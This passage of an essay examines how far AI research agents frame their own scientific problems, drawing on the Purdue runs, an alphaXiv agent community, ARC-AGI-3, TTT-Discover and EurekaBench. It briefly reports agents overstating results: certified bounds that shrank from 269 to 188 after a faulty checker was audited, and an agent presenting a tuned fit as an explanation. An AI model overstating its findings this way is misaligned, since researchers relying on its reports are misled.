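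The agents did catch serious errors of their own. They had written software that finds lower bounds for optimisation problems, which are guarantees that no solution can have a value below a certain number. Each bound comes with a certificate that a separate program can check. The agents first reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 test problems. An agent later audited the checking program and found that it had accepted steps it should have rejected, and only 188 bounds were still certified after the audit. A new run raised the total to 203.

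These runs may have gone better than the agents' failed attempts at the two NeurIPS questions partly because the test was easier. Gusev and Bernal Neira report no expert grading of their corpus comparable to the grading of the two NeurIPS papers. The agents at Purdue could also leave a problem that wasn't working, which the NeurIPS agents could not.

### What the name of a field settles

A field has accepted questions, methods and standards for what counts as an advance, and an agent can find most of these in the literature. The Purdue agents took their problems and techniques from the papers they had collected. They got nothing from papers they could not access, so open problems stated only in those papers remained unsolved.

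Several of the boldest claims concern questions that people had already posed. In mixed-integer nonlinear programming, the agents reportedly disproved one published conjecture about multilinear relaxations, resolved three about combining quadratic inequalities, and answered open questions about the pooling problem, a standard problem about blending materials. Choosing these questions from a large literature takes some judgement, but mathematicians had already framed them.

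Other results look more like answers to questions the agents posed themselves. In their summary of the work on quantum interior-point methods, the agents conclude that the main obstacle in the hard cases they studied is often loading data and reading out answers, not the linear algebra. Working out what is holding a field back is a large part of choosing what to study. If this conclusion is right and new, it is better evidence of independent framing than any of the conjectures.

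People also made choices beyond setting the scope. Some descriptions included a named researcher's interests, which helped the agents judge what was relevant. Gusev and Bernal Neira decided when to turn notes into papers and which topics to write up, though they relied on the agents' lists and recommendations. They also chose mostly theoretical areas, where someone can check a result without a laboratory.

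Even so, nobody wrote a task, a dataset or an evaluator for any of the 45 potential papers. The same kind of prompt worked in every field, with only the scope and the tools changed. If a reasonable share of the results survives review, this is strong evidence that people don't have to build each task in theoretical research.

### A community of agents on alphaXiv

A larger experiment, in machine learning, ran from 19 August to 12 November 2026 on alphaXiv, a platform for discussing preprints (papers that no journal has yet reviewed). Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports that 936 agents published 936 studies in those 12 weeks. Each agent typically took one study from literature review to publication, while exchanging criticism and code with others.

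The Russian-language report *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* counts 35 participating laboratories. People at these laboratories chose broad themes, supplied the computing and set the budgets, while the agents chose the hypotheses, designs and analyses. Many of the studies were about how to train language models further, how these models work internally, or how research agents themselves behave.

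Without human direction, the agents kept returning to small open models and minor variations on existing benchmarks. According to Times Higher Education, the project's researchers found a new method, concept or problem setting in 20 per cent of the agents' studies and 89 per cent of recent human preprints, although the two groups covered a similar range of topics.

Some of this difference may have causes other than poor imagination. Small models take less compute to experiment on, so a limited budget favours them. The two sets of papers may also have gone through different amounts of selection. People often abandon a project that turns up nothing new, whereas this community produced as many studies as it had agents. But neither explanation seems large enough to account for the whole gap between 20 and 89 per cent.

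### What AI judges can see

Two AI judges compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar human preprints without knowing which were which. They scored them from 1 to 10:

| | Agents' papers | Human preprints |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The agents' lead on rigour is less impressive than it looks, because the judges read only the text. A paper can describe careful controls while its code contains a mistake. One laboratory in the project started a journal whose AI reviewers also ran the code and examined the data, and they caught flaws that text-only reviewers had missed.

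AI judges may also be too generous to work by other AI systems. In *Agent Laboratory* (2025), automated reviewers gave agents' papers an average of 6.1 out of 10, while human reviewers gave them 3.8. The models used are now old, so the gap may have changed. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite other work in which models favoured their own output.

Such a bias would exaggerate the agents' advantage on rigour and hide some of their disadvantage on novelty, so the finding that their work was less novel is more reliable than the finding that it was more rigorous. Judges who share a model's habits may also have trouble recognising an important idea that departs from those habits. A high score for significance would then be weak evidence that the work is important.

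The agents' weakness does not seem to be a general inability to try unusual things. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) compared agents with human medal winners on machine-learning engineering tasks set by people. The agents explored more novel solutions, but these had less impact. In 92 cases where an agent had reached a highly novel solution, it usually went on making small improvements. Agents abandoned only 6.5 per cent of the low-impact solutions but 16.4 per cent of the high-impact ones, whereas a sensible researcher would abandon low-impact solutions more often.

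The human contributions to the two large experiments were similar:

| | Purdue runs | alphaXiv community |
|---|---|---|
| **The question** | People named a topic or field; the agents chose the problems | People chose broad themes; the agents chose the hypotheses |
| **The form of the answer** | Notes, then papers on request; proposals in catalysis | A study with code and data |
| **The data or training** | Papers that the agents had mostly collected; no retraining reported | The agents' own experiments, within a budget; no retraining of the agents reported |
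| **The evaluator** | Fresh agents, computation and some Lean proofs, then partial checks by people | Other agents, then AI judges |
| **The judgement that the result mattered** | The agents ranked topics; people decided which to write up | People sorted through the studies afterwards |

### Twelve models with similar ideas

If different models tend to have the same ideas, a thousand agents will explore less than you would expect from their number. Bisht and colleagues tested this in an experiment they call the "hypothesis hivemind". They used 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI, and 102 papers, of which 50 were on AI for materials science and 52 were from *PLOS Biology*.

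The models had two tasks. In the first, they read a summary of a paper's experiments and had to recover the hypothesis behind them. This task has a right answer, so the replies should be similar. In the second, they read the full paper and proposed new hypotheses to extend it, which leaves much more room for variety. Each model did each task ten times for every paper.

To compare the answers, the team converted each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two embeddings, a and b, is the cosine of the angle between them:

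similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

The similarity score is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. On the open-ended task for materials science, answers from different companies' models had an average similarity of 0.64, compared with 0.72 for repeated answers from one model. For biology, the figures were 0.69 and 0.76. Switching to another company's model therefore added only a little more variety than asking the same model again.

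The team also calculated the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct answers a set contains. Ten identical answers score 1 and ten unrelated ones score 10. For materials science, ten hypotheses from one model scored 2.9, and one from each of ten models scored 3.6. The biology scores were 2.6 and 3.1. These scores are easier to interpret than the cosines but add little independent evidence, because ten answers with a similarity of 0.72 between every pair would score about 3.1.

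Bisht and colleagues report no human baseline in their main text, which is a serious gap. Ten biologists who read the same paper might also suggest similar next steps, and their answers would share much of that paper's vocabulary, which raises the cosine. The experiment shows that models from different companies give similar answers, but not that their answers vary less than people's. Bisht and colleagues do cite a study in which leading models scored below the average of the top half of human participants on a test of finding unrelated concepts. But a model could score below that average and still do better than most people, and the test did not involve scientific hypotheses.

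Several models may suggest the same experiment because it is the best one, so high similarity is not always a fault. Bisht and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences has narrowed the models' output, but they did not compare models before and after such training.

### Too many results to review

Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that checking each of their 45 potential papers and 8 experimental programmes would take at least three working days. At three days each, one person would need about 160 working days, or more than seven months, to review what the agents produced in a few weeks. Three days is probably too few for a long mathematical draft.

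Other projects have the same problem. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a system that found about 6,500 candidate problems in 51,000 papers. Automated grading selected 77 results, experts reviewed only 15, and one result later turned out to be already known. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Of those who save time with AI, 46 per cent spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

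The preprint archive arXiv is also filling up. According to RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?*, it received 20,569 papers in September 2024, 26,646 a year later and 40,363 in September 2026. The archive now limits each user to two submissions a month, which reduces the number of papers but doesn't show which are worth reading. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard says he can no longer look through each day's new papers without AI tools to pick out the best.

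Agents can do some of the reviewing, but models trained on similar data tend to miss the same errors, so adding more agents helps less than adding independent reviewers would. Nine independent reviewers who each miss a particular error 30 per cent of the time would all miss it in only about 2 of 100,000 cases. But Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a panel of nine AI judges that was worth only about two independent votes, and two independent reviewers would both miss the error in 9 per cent of cases. Gusev and Bernal Neira recommend using models from different developers and having experts check a random sample of what the agents accept to measure the error rate.

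In controlled trials, human reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted in a manuscript. A random audit could show fairly soon whether agents are better at finding errors.

Finding out whether agents choose important problems will take longer. They can evidently generate workable questions, at least in theory and machine learning, so people no longer have to supply each one. But most of these questions are close to existing work. Expert reviewers often disagree about which papers matter, so a more reliable test is whether other researchers later use a result. The Purdue agents were prompted to put importance and usefulness ahead of the number of results. Their notes are public, including work that nobody chose to write up, so in a few years researchers will be able to compare the agents' recommendations with what their fields used.

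## What carries over from one problem to the next

Side by side, the seven cases differ most in how much of the task people had to build:

| | The question | The form of the answer | The data or training | The evaluator | The judgement that the result mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AlphaFold** | People chose it | People chose it | Decades of collected structures and a new network | An error measure and a contest, both devised by people | Biologists, beforehand |
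| **Matrix multiplication** | People chose it | A game for AlphaTensor; a program for AlphaEvolve | Purpose-built training for AlphaTensor; none for AlphaEvolve | People wrote it both times | Mathematicians, beforehand |
| **Mathematics and physics** | Mostly old, published problems | Usually clear from the problem's statement | None reported for the problem | The agents' own checks, then people and often Lean | Mathematicians and physicists, mostly beforehand |
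| **Robot laboratories** | People chose it, leaving more room for the system in the latest projects | Mostly people's choice | Laboratories and databases that people built; no retraining reported for the general-purpose models | Instruments and software, with corrections by people | Mostly people |
| **Biomedical assistants** | People chose it, sometimes vaguely | Fixed in Robin, more open in the others | None reported for the problem | Language models, then laboratory tests by people | Mostly people |
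| **Machine-learning research** | A theme, a question or a list of failures from people | A paper or a training program | No retraining of the agents reported | Benchmarks that people chose, or reviewers | People |
| **A whole field** | A field or theme from people, problems from the agents | Papers, or studies with code | No retraining of the agents reported | Other agents, with partial checks by people | Agents ranked some of the work; people made the selection |

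Training a model for each problem is the step that has disappeared most completely. DeepMind trained one for AlphaFold and one for AlphaTensor, but no project that used general-purpose models reports doing so. Researchers have also mostly stopped inventing special ways to represent the answer, such as AlphaTensor's game, and in mathematics and theory they often no longer write an evaluator for each problem.

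In every case, though, people chose the question, or at least the field, and largely decided which results were worth having. When the answer depended on an experiment, they also built or ran whatever was used to check it.

The change was probably less tidy than the table suggests. The projects are prominent ones, mostly described by the people who ran them, and "none reported" doesn't rule out general training that happened to include the same material. Matrix multiplication is the only problem that both an older and a newer system worked on.

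If people no longer do this work for each problem, the system must be reusing something made earlier. This could be the model's trained parameters, a method or design, the scaffold, tools and data, or notes from earlier projects.

### Trained parameters

A general-purpose model uses the same parameters for every problem, so training in one field might help it in another. Cheng, Hao and colleagues tested this in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025). They collected problems with checkable answers in six areas: mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation (such as predicting a program's output without running it) and questions about tables. They then trained versions of the open model Qwen2.5, each on 3,000 problems from a single area, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They tested each version on all six areas.

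Training in other areas readily improved the model's performance in mathematics, code and science, but its performance in logic, simulation and tables improved much only after training on problems from the same area. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the original model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics, code and science, and that further training of almost any kind made this knowledge easier to use, while in less familiar areas the model had to learn new skills.

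Training in other areas also helped considerably less on hard competition problems in mathematics and code than on easy ones. This is discouraging for research, which is difficult and unfamiliar. But training on a mixture of all six areas worked about as well as training on the target area alone, and sometimes better. A model can therefore become good at many things because its developers trained it on those things, even if little transfers between them.

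Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, found a similar pattern in a smaller model. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after training in one area and testing in another:

| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
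| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Some of this transfer may be superficial. The science test, GPQA, gives four choices per question, so random guessing would score about 25 per cent. The model started at about 10 per cent and reached only 20 per cent after training on mathematics. It must often have failed to give a usable answer, and the training may mainly have corrected that.

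Later training can also undo earlier training. A model trained on science scored 38.3 per cent on the science test, but 25.4 per cent after further training on mathematics. When the mathematics training came first, the score was 40.8 per cent.

Studies of agents are somewhat more encouraging. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) concerns agents that work through a computer's command line. Training them on only two of eight kinds of task, debugging and system administration, also improved their performance on data and numerical tasks and changed how they worked in areas they had not practised.

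The kind of training tasks a model practices on seems to affect how much carries over to new problems. In *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026), models learned simple tasks quickly but improved little on others, while training on chains of several simple tasks led to broader improvement. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) likewise finds better transfer from environments that contain more information and require more complex planning. Even adding small amounts of irrelevant detail to what the agent sees helped.

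*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports the most relevant result for open-ended research. Models improved at mathematics and code under almost any of the training tested, including practice on chat requests scored by a reward model, which has learned human preferences. They improved on open-ended requests only when trained with such a reward model, and they improved more when the practice requests were more open-ended. Chat requests are very different from research questions, but the result is a reason to doubt that practice on checkable proofs alone will make a model better at tasks without a clear right answer.

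### Methods and designs

So far, mostly people have carried methods from one problem to another, as DeepMind's researchers did when they adapted AlphaZero into AlphaTensor and AlphaFold 2 into AlphaFold 3.

A more recent example is TTT-Discover, the system that Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, built to improve on the best known solution to a problem. It has to decide which of its earlier solutions to develop next, and for this it borrows a rule from game-playing programs. Each solution gets the score

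Q + c × P × √(1 + T) / (1 + n),

where P is larger for solutions that rank higher, n is the number of times the system has already built on this one, T is the total number of such attempts, and c sets how much to favour neglected solutions. In earlier uses of the rule, Q was the average result from a given starting point. Yuksekgonul and colleagues changed it to the best result, because a discovery needs only one success.

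The change to the formula was small, but somebody had to notice that the old version rewarded the wrong thing. Once people had adapted the method to this type of problem, it transferred well to mathematics, processor code, programming contests and biological data, with minimal tuning for each.

### Scaffolds

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes early scaffolds that gave a particular agent detailed instructions for planning and using tools. These scaffolds often transferred poorly to other agents, and even to later generations of the models they depended on. The AI Scientist's developers likewise dropped its templates after about a year.

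This may not matter much if success depends mostly on the model. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran three models in two scaffolds more than 25,000 times, on tasks from eight scientific domains. They measured each model's reasoning ability with separate questions, then estimated how much each factor contributed to success. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 per cent of the variation that their statistical model explained, the task and its breadth for 30.1 per cent, and the scaffold for only 1.5 per cent.

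GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 seem to contradict this. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, in which an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7 per cent in one scaffold and 99.9 per cent in another. These scores come from different reasoning-effort settings, but at the maximum setting the gap was still nearly 36 points. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the second scaffold. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points more than its score at maximum effort in the first.

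The two harnesses differ mainly in memory. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and summarises long conversations.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why this helped an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official scaffold discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The scaffold also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising older material raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but the explanation is plausible, and Astra's results fit it.

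Both scaffolds that Ríos-García and colleagues compared kept a running record of the work. They differed mainly in how the model requested a tool, so the 1.5 per cent is little evidence of what happens when a scaffold erases the model's memory. Their result is compatible with ARC Prize's, because changing the format may hardly matter even though losing the record of the work can be disastrous.

The ARC results also bear on whether people must frame each task. Nobody told Astra the rules or the goal of any game, yet in the second scaffold it needed fewer actions than the median tested person on 96 per cent of levels. It could evidently work out what an unfamiliar game required. But the games share one format, and ARC Prize notes that their rules are deterministic and their goals closed-ended. Unlike these games, which all have a goal to find, a research field may contain no soluble question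 of the kind an agent is looking for.

### Tools and data

Tools and data carry over most reliably, because they work for any model that can call them. The Protein Data Bank served AlphaFold and its successors, and Maria's laboratory worked with models from two companies. An agent can now call AlphaFold itself when it needs a structure, so even a system with quite a different aim doesn't have to repeat most of the work of framing the problem of predicting protein structures.

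Making data usable by agents still takes some effort. Google DeepMind recommends documented software interfaces, descriptions of what the data contain and quality checks, all of which have to be maintained. Published data also omit most failures. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which a model trained on previously unpublished failed syntheses did better than experienced chemists at predicting how to make new vanadium selenite compounds. Laboratories already have records like these, but models can't be trained on them unless the laboratories release them.

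Agents have begun to make their own tools. When ARC Prize ran Astra in a third scaffold, where it could write and run code, the model built a separate set of programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and for predicting the guards' movements. It also wrote one to compare its predictions with what happened.

François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, has proposed a system that stores reusable pieces of program in a growing library and draws on them for new problems, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*. Astra's route finder would be an obvious candidate for such a library. But ARC Prize describes new tools for each game and gives no example of Astra reusing one in the next.

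### Why a finished project leaves no trace in the model

A language model's output depends on its parameters and its context, the text it is working from. During a project, the context fills with results, mistakes and half-finished ideas that the model can use, but the parameters stay the same. If the next project starts with an empty context, the model retains nothing from the last one, even if it spent a month on a closely related problem.

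Experience from one problem can carry over to the next in only two ways. A person or a program can save notes and put them into the next context, or retraining can build the experience into the model's parameters. Retraining may happen much later, when developers train a new model on published papers or past conversations. In the dispute over Claude's enzyme finding, Mestre suspected that this had happened, and Anthropic denied it.

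TTT-Discover retrains a model while it is still working on a problem. A person supplies a description of the problem, a program that scores attempts and, usually, a starting solution. In each of 50 rounds, the openly released model gpt-oss-120b makes 512 attempts, and the software adjusts a small set of added parameters to favour the most promising attempts. A full run costs about $500.

Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the average reward. TTT-Discover instead raises

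log(average of e^(βR)),

where R is the reward for an attempt and a larger β gives more weight to exceptional results. Suppose that one strategy always scores 5, while another scores 10 once in ten attempts and 0 otherwise. Their averages are 5 and 1. With β = 1, however, the formula gives 5 for the steady strategy and about 7.7 for the erratic one, so training favours the strategy that occasionally does very well.

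TTT-Discover lowered the bound on Erdős's overlap problem to 0.380876, compared with AlphaEvolve's 0.380924. The same model without retraining reached 0.380906 in the same number of attempts, so retraining accounts for only part of the gain. TTT-Discover also wrote faster code than any human contestant for an operation used in AlphaFold. It did not beat the record on another inequality, and it showed no significant improvement over the best human entry in a second code contest.

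For the AlphaFold operation, Yuksekgonul and colleagues also switched off parts of the system. These are the best running times, in microseconds, so lower is better:

| | Builds on earlier solutions | Starts afresh each time |
|---|---|---|
| **With retraining** | 1,203 | 5,274 |
| **Without retraining** | 2,061 | 5,352 |

Retraining alone achieved almost nothing, while saving earlier solutions helped a great deal. Adding retraining to the saved solutions cut the time by a further 42 per cent. These results come from one problem, and more tuning might have changed the figures.

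These experiments complicate the claim that each new problem requires retraining. TTT-Discover does retrain for every problem, and the new parameters are not meant to be useful for anything else. But the retraining is automatic and cheap, so it need not involve people. People are still needed for the scoring program, which must give partial credit because the method cannot yet learn from a plain yes or no.

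Others have looked for ways to learn from a single problem with less retraining. In *Evolving in Thought Space*, Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2026) propose a system that retrains only a small model, which suggests changes of strategy, while a larger model with fixed parameters writes the solutions. The system in *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) does no retraining. It updates an external memory during the search, which the paper reports is more efficient than changing the parameters.

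### Notes from earlier work

Carrying lessons to a different problem is harder. The simplest way is for people to write them down. Google DeepMind describes "skills", often plain text files, that tell an agent how to do a task and what to produce. Natasha Latysheva, one of the scientists behind AlphaGenome, has put parts of her research process into such files. People learned these lessons, but any number of agents can now use them.

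Agents do not always make good use of a record of earlier work. Ríos-García and colleagues gave agents the opening steps of a successful attempt at the same task. In routine work, such as building a model to predict a material's properties, one or two steps improved the success rate. When agents had to identify unknown ions or molecules, the record helped only if it contained nearly the whole solution. In 68 per cent of the runs examined, agents ignored evidence they had gathered themselves, which may help explain why a few recorded steps made little difference in the identification tasks. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

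Training can target this weakness. *Connect the Dots* (2026) describes a small model that practised on sequences of four related tasks in a simple game to learn to use experience from early tasks in later ones. It earned higher rewards on the later tasks, even when the sequences grew to eight tasks and the games became harder.

Two studies have looked at notes carried from one scientific field to another. In *Economy of Minds* (2026), an agent's instructions evolved through tasks in physics, chemistry and pharmacology, and the agent later used them on a problem in platinum spectroscopy. The instructions told the agent to identify the governing principle, count the equations and unknowns, check for symmetry and test the answer against the original observation. They contained no facts about platinum. However, the evidence is a list of successful episodes, so it doesn't show how often the same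 routine failed.

*RecurSciBench* (2026) is a better test because it measures losses as well as gains. Agents first improve themselves on modelling tasks from one science, then attempt 20 tasks from four sciences. One system, HyperAgents, did 5.09 per cent better in physics after practising physics, but between 0.86 and 8.73 per cent worse after practising any of the other three.

Another system, EvoScientist, did not improve at chemistry after practising it, but its physics score rose by 7.28 per cent. The gain came from two tasks that required predictions beyond the range of the measurements. While working on chemistry, the agent had recorded a rule to check a model under the same conditions as the final test. For instance, if the task is to predict how a curve continues, the agent should hold back the end of the known part and try to predict that first. The rule probably carried over because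 it is as useful in physics as in chemistry.

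## Why people have had to frame each new kind of problem

People now prepare less for each problem because models, tools and notes are reused. But reuse doesn't explain why people had to prepare so much before, or why they have still chosen the question, or at least the field, in every case so far. Researchers have proposed several reasons, though one that explains the past well may not apply to every future system.

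### Inventing the right concepts

Battleday and Gershman think the obstacle is conceptual, and that great scientists are unusually good at finding something worth optimising, rather than at optimising itself. A scientist has to decide which phenomena a theory should explain (domain specification) and what existing knowledge it must respect (constraint specification). After that, finding the theory is an optimisation problem. But scientists often discover halfway that they are working on the wrong problem, and go back to change the domain or the constraints.

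Herbert Simon and Patrick Langley took nearly the opposite view. With two colleagues they built BACON, a program that King describes as looking for simple regularities in tables of measurements, such as a constant ratio or product. If the pressure of a gas doubles whenever its volume halves, their product stays the same, and a program that detects this has found a law. According to Battleday and Gershman, Simon and Langley held that scientific thinking is ordinary problem solving applied to different and sometimes harder problems. If so, formulating a problem should be another kind of search that a machine could carry out.

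The two sides' best shared example is the discovery of oxygen. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that metals contain an inflammable substance, phlogiston, and lose it when they turn into a powder called calx. A program called STAHLp, by Rose and Langley, started from two statements of the period:

- mercury = calx + phlogiston
- calx = mercury + a gas

Putting the first into the second gives

calx = calx + phlogiston + gas,

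and cancelling the calx leaves phlogiston and a gas equal to nothing. STAHLp treats this as an error. It lists possible repairs and picks the one that disturbs the fewest other statements, which is to add the gas to the mercury side of the first statement. Mercury, in other words, combines with oxygen when it turns into calx.

Battleday and Gershman, following an earlier critique by Chalmers, French and Hofstadter, object that Rose and Langley had already done the difficult part. Rose and Langley picked two facts out of a large and inconsistent record. They allowed a gas to appear in the equations, although chemists in continental Europe did not think that air combined chemically with other substances. They also required the equations to balance, at a time when many people believed that a substance could vanish. Antoine Lavoisier had to work all this out for himself. He began to treat air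 as a chemical substance and measure it along with the solids and liquids, and he needed new equipment when the densities of different "airs" did not match.

This argument is equally convincing about STAHLp and AlphaFold, which cannot reject coordinates as the wrong kind of answer, but it is less convincing about the agents of 2026. Battleday and Gershman argue that such systems will never choose new problems because they lack the knowledge needed to do so. That may be true of a program that contains only a few chemical names, but language models are trained on many papers in which scientists formulate problems. In 2024, Battleday and Gershman also thought that AI could not make even the modest reformulations that graduate students make. Since then, the agents at Purdue have found their own problems in the literature, and one of Lossfunk's agents changed its question after an experiment failed.

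Neither is close to what Lavoisier did. King still considers it an unsolved problem to get a machine to invent concepts that its designers did not specify. But very few human scientists invent such concepts either, so the fact that agents haven't done it in a few years of work is weak evidence that machines can't.

### Prediction without insight

The benchmark *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) comes closer to testing the disagreement. It gives agents 26 research problems that scientists have only partly solved. Each starts with an observation that puzzled experts. In one, different models of turbulence predict different power outputs for the same fusion reactor under the same conditions. The agent has four hours to run experiments in a simulator, then submits an explanation, a program that implements it, and a log of its experiments. It can search the web, but not for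 the research behind the problem. Neuroscience and astrophysics account for 17 of the problems, and four other fields account for the rest.

The scoring has three parts. Two language models act as judges and first check whether the explanation respects basic facts of the field. The program then makes predictions on data the agent has not seen. Finally, the judges check whether the explanation makes specific points clear, such as why ice in an Antarctic ice shelf deforms differently when squeezed and when stretched. They have 306 such questions across all the problems. The combined score is the share of available points earned for prediction and insight, but it falls to zero if the explanation contradicts any of the basic facts.

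| | Predictive accuracy (%) | Insight (%) | Problems that failed the basic checks | Combined score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4 | 42.4 | 15 of 26 | 29.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4 | 29.4 | 10 of 26 | 28.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.9 | 36.2 | 15 of 26 | 27.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.9 | 25.9 | 17 of 26 | 19.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.7 | 26.9 | 16 of 26 | 18.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.9 | 24.4 | 15 of 26 | 14.6 |
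| Kimi K3 | 28.8 | 25.2 | 16 of 26 | 12.9 |
| Human scientists | 48.8 | 69.7 | 0 of 26 | 63.7 |

The best agents predicted almost as well as the scientists but explained much less, which is roughly what Battleday and Gershman would expect. In a neuroscience problem, one agent adjusted the strength of the connections between neurons until its model matched the target, then presented the fit as an explanation. In the fusion problem, Claude Fable 5.1 suspected that one of its results was a numerical artefact but never ran the test that would have settled it. The instructions don't account for the weak explanations, since they stated that another scientist would evaluate the agents' insights as well as their accuracy.

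Geng and colleagues also gave Fable 5.1 the insight questions in advance on two of the problems. The part of the combined score that came from insight rose by 32.5 percentage points on one and 15.8 on the other. General advice to look for an explanation that would be useful in later research added only 10.0 and 7.9 points. This is about as close as anyone has come to measuring the value of human framing, since the same model did much better in the same simulator once people had specified what to find out. But the model had also seen the questions it would be scored on, which would raise anyone's score.

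The human scores are not directly comparable with the agents'. The scientists had no four-hour limit, and many of the questions come from their own findings, so an agent that discovered something else would usually get no credit. But the judges may have scored the agents too generously. They could use the simulator to work out what an explanation implied, and when they had no simulator, Fable 5.1's insight score fell from 42.4 to 22.7 per cent. Nearly half of the original score therefore seems to have come from the judges' own work. People had also picked the puzzling observations and built the simulators, so the benchmark tests only part of the hard problem.

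I think this supports Battleday and Gershman fairly well as far as current systems go, but it is much weaker evidence of a permanent barrier. Anthropic's three models, in order of release, scored 26.9, 36.2 and 42.4 per cent on insight. Three scores on one benchmark can't show that the gap will close, but a gap caused by something no machine could ever do should not shrink like this.

### Situations that nobody planned for

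François Chollet's essay *AI is cognitive automation, not cognitive autonomy*, written when driverless taxis were just appearing in San Francisco, distinguishes software that applies human concepts from a mind that sets its own goals and adapts to what its creators did not foresee. He writes that automation can at best handle "known unknowns over known tasks", while intelligence can handle unknown unknowns. The next protein given to AlphaFold is a known unknown. Nobody knows its shape, but the designers knew that the input would be a string of amino acids and the answer a set of coordinates. On this account, people have to frame each new kind of problem because the software can handle only the kinds they planned for.

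Chollet was still sceptical in late 2025. In a conference talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (Chollet, 2025), he said that large-scale training had stopped producing gains in true generalisation. When scores rose on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of his puzzles, he attributed the rise to "preemptive brute forcing", according to press coverage quoted by firestar464 and Yuli Ban in a forum thread, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*. He believed that OpenAI had trained its models on large numbers of generated puzzles to try to anticipate every possible task.

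GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, in one of the two main scaffolds, has changed Chollet's forecast. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that he now thinks progress is twice as fast as he had predicted and expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner. But ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, does not claim that Astra is AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", as TNW reports. The foundation is now considering how to test open-ended innovation, which a game with a fixed goal can't test.

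Astra's notes from the games are more relevant to framing than its score. ARC Prize found that the model devised its own compact shorthand for the objects, the rules and the order of its planned actions, whereas Rose and Langley had to supply STAHLp's notation. The games are far simpler than chemistry, but a system that devises its own notation is not limited to representations people have prepared for the task.

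Outsiders can't rule out that OpenAI trained Astra on many similar games. In practice, this may not matter much. If developers can anticipate enough kinds of problem in one round of training, nobody has to prepare the model for each kind separately, even if it couldn't handle a kind that the training missed.

### Slow and ambiguous answers

Bisht and colleagues put more weight on feedback. They argue that current agents are useful collaborators but not built for autonomous natural science, and that larger models and better tools won't be enough to change this. In their view, the seriousness of the problems depends on how many resources it takes to find out that an answer is wrong, and how complete that feedback is. They do not think AI scientists are impossible. They recommend, among other things, training on scientific simulations and giving agents a lasting record of their beliefs and goals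 that they can revise during an investigation.

Some attempts take far longer to check than others. A computer that checks a proof in ten seconds can check about three million in a year. If it runs simulations that take five hours each, it can complete about 1,750. A team that needs two months for each synthesis can complete six. TTT-Discover, which retrains a model while it works on a problem, makes 25,600 attempts in a full run. Checking them one after another would take three days at ten seconds each, nearly 15 years at five hours, and more than 4,000 years at two months.

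A system that can make only six attempts can't learn much by trial and error, so someone has to narrow the options first. Most of the cases fit this pattern. People did the least preparation in mathematics and the most in laboratory work. In machine learning, the agents did well when they had a quickly measured score to improve and badly when they didn't.

Engineers can make experiments faster. Molecule.one's laboratory was running 12,000 small reactions a week in 2025, so 25,600 would take it just over two weeks. Ambiguity in the results is harder to remove. A proof assistant gives a clear verdict, but a simulation gives only an estimate, and two groups may interpret a real sample's X-ray pattern differently, as happened with A-Lab. If a battery material conducts ions worse than predicted, the sample may be faulty or the theory of how the ions move may be wrong.

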